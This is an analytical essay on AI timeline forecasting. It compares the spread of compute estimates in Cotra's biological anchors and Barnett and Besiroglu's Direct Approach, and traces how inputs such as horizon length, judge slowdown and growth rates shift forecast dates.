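Barnett and Besiroglu give both k and the slowdown factor S a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They state the 15th and 85th percentiles of each, and the rest of this table follows from those.

| Input | 15th to 85th percentile | Width, orders of magnitude | Resulting width in compute | Standard deviation in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
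| k | 3,129 to 141,714 tokens | 1.66 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| S | 9.85 to 289 | 1.47 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Both | | | 14.4 | 7.0 |

The central estimate is about 10³⁵ FLOP. The 15th to 85th percentiles run from roughly 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP, and the 5th to 95th from roughly 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁶. The bottom of the wider range is close to what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Nearly a quarter of the probability lies above 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which Barnett had called a reasonable hard upper bound.

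Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution is therefore at least as wide as the one in biological anchors, which they criticised for spanning over 20 orders of magnitude. They can still argue that theirs is easier to narrow, because it depends mostly on two numbers.

The combined figures assume that errors in k and S are independent. But compute depends only on the ratio of k to S, so errors in the same direction partly cancel. A forecaster who thinks judges miss a lot might choose a high S and a long k to compensate. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 7.0 to 4.9. Liu's low k and low S also offset each other.

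### The spread from H

Cotra puts 20% of her weight on the short-horizon anchor, 30% on the medium one and 15% on the long one. Epoch AI's summary swaps the short and long weights, but Cotra writes that the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together get 35%, which works only if the short horizon gets 20%. The median H across the three neural-network anchors is about 5 hours with her weights and about 16 hours with the swapped ones.

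H is log-uniform within each range. Its 15th percentile is 29 seconds and its 85th is 130 days, so H alone contributes a spread of 5.6 orders of magnitude between those percentiles. The standard deviation is 2.4 orders of magnitude.

In orders of magnitude, Cotra's range for H is over three times as wide as Barnett and Besiroglu's range for k, but it adds only about half as much spread to the compute estimate. For k to add as little spread as H, a forecaster would have to be 70% confident that k was between about 9,000 and 50,000 tokens.

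### Other sources of spread in biological anchors

Model size may contribute more uncertainty to the compute estimate than H, although Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She allowed for a transformative model to be about three orders of magnitude larger or smaller than the brain. In the neural-network anchors, each order of magnitude in model size adds about 1.8 orders of magnitude to compute. If her three orders of magnitude are a 95% range, model size contributes a standard deviation of about 2.8 orders of magnitude, not counting any uncertainty about the brain itself.

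A figure she gives for another purpose suggests the total. She reports that ruling out compute levels that developers had already tried removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. If that distribution is roughly a bell curve centred on 10³¹ FLOP, its standard deviation must be about 4.5. H varies by only three orders of magnitude within the short range, which accounts for 0.9. Nearly all the rest has to come from model size and the scaling law. (As a check, the same calculation for the lifetime anchor, for which Cotra assumed a spread of about 5, predicts that 35% should be removed. She reports 30%.)

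The three neural-network anchors combined then have a standard deviation of about 5.0, and H accounts for a little over a fifth of the variance. H could still be the largest single source of variance if the other terms divided the rest evenly, but her range for model size makes that doubtful.

The data exponent α seems to add less uncertainty than H. For a model 100,000 times larger than those a forecaster has data on, changing α by 0.1 changes the compute estimate by half an order of magnitude. α would need a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 to add as much uncertainty as H. Only the raw exponents from Hilton and colleagues' experiments vary that much, and the researchers warned against taking those literally.

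The choice of anchor also widens the estimate. Under Cotra's weights, the medians of the six anchors have a standard deviation of 3.5, and part of that spread again comes from H.

If all six anchors are about as wide as the short-horizon one, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 5.7 orders of magnitude, and its 5th to 95th percentiles span about 19. This leaves out the 10% chance that every anchor is too low, a case for which Cotra had no real estimate. By this rough calculation, the biological anchors estimate is somewhat narrower than the Direct Approach's before either is adjusted for the fact that nobody has trained TAI yet.

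### Ruling out compute levels that developers have already reached

Both distributions give some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing TAI. For the Direct Approach, the percentiles above imply about a 7% chance that 10²⁵ FLOP is enough. The largest training run when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote used roughly that much.

The simplest correction is to delete the probability below 10²⁵ and scale up the rest. This raises the median about fivefold and narrows the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles from 23 orders of magnitude to 20, because the 5th percentile rises by about three orders of magnitude while the 95th hardly moves.

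Barnett and Besiroglu reject this correction because it makes the probability jump abruptly at 10²⁵. If 10²⁵ FLOP produced nothing close to TAI, then 2 × 10²⁵ probably wouldn't be enough either. They say they know of no principled way to handle this, and use the following model instead:

1. Between one record training run and the next, TAI has some chance of arriving per unit of time.
2. That chance is a power law in the size of the run, so it has a constant and an exponent.
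3. The original distribution for compute determines which values of the constant are plausible at first.
4. Each period that passes without TAI makes the values that predicted an early arrival less likely.
5. The new distribution gives, for each amount of compute, the probability that TAI would arrive within a year of reaching it.

The exponent is a free parameter that determines how far above 10²⁵ the correction extends. The lower end of the forecast therefore depends partly on a smoothing choice unrelated to k or S.

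The correction does little to narrow the range of k. If S is 53, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to a k of about 600 tokens, so the absence of TAI rules out only values below that, and Barnett and Besiroglu's 15th percentile was already 3,129. The correction has more effect on combinations of S and k. If S is 289, the same run corresponds to a k of about 3,300 tokens, so a forecaster can no longer combine a very high S with a low k.

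Cotra bases her correction on an argument about markets. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. Companies could have paid far more, so if a slightly larger run were enough for TAI, someone would probably have done one already, or at least have built models with a massive economic impact. She therefore sets the probability to zero below 10²³ FLOP, reduces it by less and less between 10²³ and 10²⁷, and leaves it unchanged above that.

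This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others. The lifetime anchor's median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra also counted the lost probability against the anchor itself, which is one reason she gave it only 5%. (She describes this as almost a factor of two against it, although losing 30% would justify a factor of only about 1.4.)

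Her correction constrains H even less. With H at one second, her median for the short range scales down to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well above anything the correction excludes. It mainly rules out a much smaller model.

Forecasters have to repeat the correction as training runs grow. If developers reach 10²⁷ FLOP and still have no TAI, deleting everything below that removes about 12% of the original Direct Approach distribution and raises the median to roughly 10³⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who relied only on this correction would keep raising her estimate of the compute required as training runs grew, even if the models were getting much more capable.

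### What better knowledge would buy

The next table shows the spread that would remain if a forecaster learned more about one input. It leaves out the correction for compute levels already reached. "Within a factor of two" means a 70% chance that the true value is between half and double the estimate.

| What the forecaster learns | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile, orders of magnitude |
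| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Approach as published | 7.0 | 23 |
| S within a factor of two | 5.5 | 18 |
| S exactly | 5.2 | 17 |
| k exactly | 4.6 | 15 |
| Re-fitted scaling law | 6.0 | 20 |
| Re-fitted scaling law and S exactly | 4.5 | 15 |
| Neural-network anchors as published | 5.0 | 16 |
| H confined to one of the three ranges | 4.5 | 15 |

Barnett and Besiroglu say that experiments could reduce their uncertainty by several orders of magnitude. This is right for S. A fairly rough measurement of S would narrow the 5th to 95th percentile range by almost five orders of magnitude, and a perfect one by only about one more. But the forecast would still cover 17 or 18 orders of magnitude, because experiments on existing models can't measure the k that TAI requires.

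Learning S would also move the centre of the forecast, by almost five orders of magnitude if S turned out to be 10.

The re-fitted scaling law narrows the forecast because its exponent on k is 5.6 instead of 6.5. A forecaster who trusted the original paper's error bars would have thought such a change almost impossible. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, whereas the original team probably had fewer than 500. The fitting program's early stop also made the error bars far too small.

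The re-fitted α and β each have a standard error of 0.02. If the fit is most reliable in the middle of the original data, at around a billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, these errors add only about half an order of magnitude to the compute estimate. The choice of which runs to include affects the estimate more. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of the 245 runs, which had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. *Now this is forecasting* lists the constants with those five runs included. Those constants give a requirement near 10³¹ FLOP, about thirty times lower than the re-fitted law gives without the five runs.

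Epoch AI's five-sevenths adjustment to its interactive model reduces the standard deviation from 7.0 to 5.0, about as much as measuring S exactly would. But the reduction comes from a judgement about the upper bound, which is uncertain, not from new knowledge of k or S.

For biological anchors, knowing which range H belongs to reduces the total spread by only about a tenth. Knowing H exactly would reduce it little further, since model size and the scaling law would still contribute about 4.4. Knowing the range would still be useful, because the medians for the short and long ranges are seven orders of magnitude apart.

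### From compute to dates

The effect of this uncertainty on a forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. *Now this is forecasting* describes several tests with Epoch AI's interactive model, whose median at the time was 2033. The middle column below is calculated from the changed percentiles, before the five-sevenths adjustment.

| Change | Effect on central compute estimate, orders of magnitude | Median date |
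| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2033 |
| S between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | +2.5 | 2039 |
| k ten times higher | +6.5 | 2057 |
| S between 2 and 5 | +8.0 | 2076 |

The ranges for S are 10th to 90th percentiles. The post accurately describes the first change as narrowing in on the more optimistic estimates of human judgment, but the later date comes mainly from the fall in the median S from 53 to 22. Narrowing the range around 53 would have had much less effect.

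Each further order of magnitude of compute takes more years to reach than the last. The model limits developers' spending to a share of world output, and it caps algorithmic progress and the gains from specialised hardware. Growth therefore slows, and a requirement that developers don't meet while growth is fast may take decades longer to reach.

Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median in these tests was 2025, because the model had already ruled out most of the low compute values. Uncertainty about k and S therefore mostly adds probability to late dates. The unchanged model gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and a 21% chance of no TAI by 2100. Epoch AI's summary of biological anchors gives a 22% chance of no TAI by 2100.

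The post also reports results from Epoch's published code, which uses somewhat different assumptions, under the old and re-fitted scaling laws. The re-fitted law moved the median date from 2054 to 2044 and raised the probability of TAI by 2030 from 10% to 19%.

### Cotra's move towards shorter horizons

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. Part of the reason was that she assumed shorter horizons. She did so because she had changed her mind about which skills the first transformative model would need, not because she had found long-horizon skills easier to train than she had thought.

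Her original report assumed that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research and engineering would be enough. If the field needs ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that speed it up tenfold would cut that to one. The model that matters is then the AI developer, which can be smaller and learn from short tasks close to its training data. Her main argument for a long H had been that the model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, and an AI developer doesn't need to.

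One reader objected that AI research is limited by compute as well as by labour, since recent records on two benchmarks came from fairly simple methods and massive compute. If so, a model that automates the researchers' work may not speed up progress very much, and the argument for the lower standard is weaker.

Cotra's update doesn't isolate the effect of H, but her earlier numbers allow a rough upper bound. Moving all the weight of the neural-network anchors to the short range lowers the median H from about 5 hours to 32 seconds, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to her forecast, this brings the date forward by about five years. The growth rates she assumed for the years after 2025 combine to only about 2.5-fold a year, which gives about seven years. She didn't move all the weight, so the change in H alone probably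 accounts for a smaller shift. The lower standard also made the required model smaller, and reducing model size by one order of magnitude reduces compute by nearly two.

However, Cotra also raised α to 1 after the Chinchilla paper, which increased her compute estimate. Uncertainty about model size now widens the estimate slightly more, because each order of magnitude in size adds 2.0 orders of magnitude to compute instead of 1.8.

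The discovery of a better way to train models can move the two forecasts in opposite directions, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra fixed the size of the model, so learning that this size needs more data raises the compute requirement and makes the forecast later. The Direct Approach fixes the loss, so a more efficient way to reach that loss lowers the requirement.

Cotra's dates also became more concentrated. Her probability had risen from 10% to 60% over about 32 years, from 2032 to 2064, and now did so over 24, from 2026 to 2050. Some readers thought its growth slowed too abruptly after 2040, from nearly 4 percentage points a year to 1. She replied that spending on training was growing fast from a low base and couldn't keep doing so for decades, so the chance of crossing the threshold in any given year should be highest while that fast growth lasted.

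### Which inputs decided Cotra's dates

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective concludes that the horizon anchors made little difference to Cotra's dates. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the medium range was already near the centre of her distribution, with the short and long ranges on either side. H still matters, since the gap between the short and long medians corresponds to almost 13 years at 3.6-fold growth and nearly 7 at the 10.7-fold growth that actually occurred.

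The retrospective also argues that all three horizon ranges were wrong. A horizon of seconds can't be enough, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and a horizon of years seems too long, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. It cites a guess by the AI Futures team that serious self-improvement needs a horizon between a few weeks and a few months.

This treats H as a task time horizon, but a model's success at hour-long tasks doesn't rule out a short H. A much smaller model that isn't transformative is also consistent with the short-horizon anchor, which predicts a requirement of around 10³¹ FLOP. Even if the two lengths were the same, a few weeks to a few months would fall inside Cotra's long range, which starts at 12 days.

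The retrospective is more convincing about growth rates. Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, she relied mostly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can do yet. Later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks and is faster on hard ones, which have more room for improvement.

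Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch's newer growth figures and got 2030 without shortening the horizon.

Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher quoted in the 2026 retrospective, had criticised Cotra's model for using single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Nearly all the spread in her dates therefore came from the compute requirement, including H. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the retrospective's median.

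An error in a length affects the compute requirement once, but an error in a growth rate compounds every year. Growth of 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold adds a difference of almost half an order of magnitude each year. That difference reaches one standard deviation of the uncertainty from horizon length (H) after five years, and one standard deviation of the uncertainty from detection length (k) after eleven.
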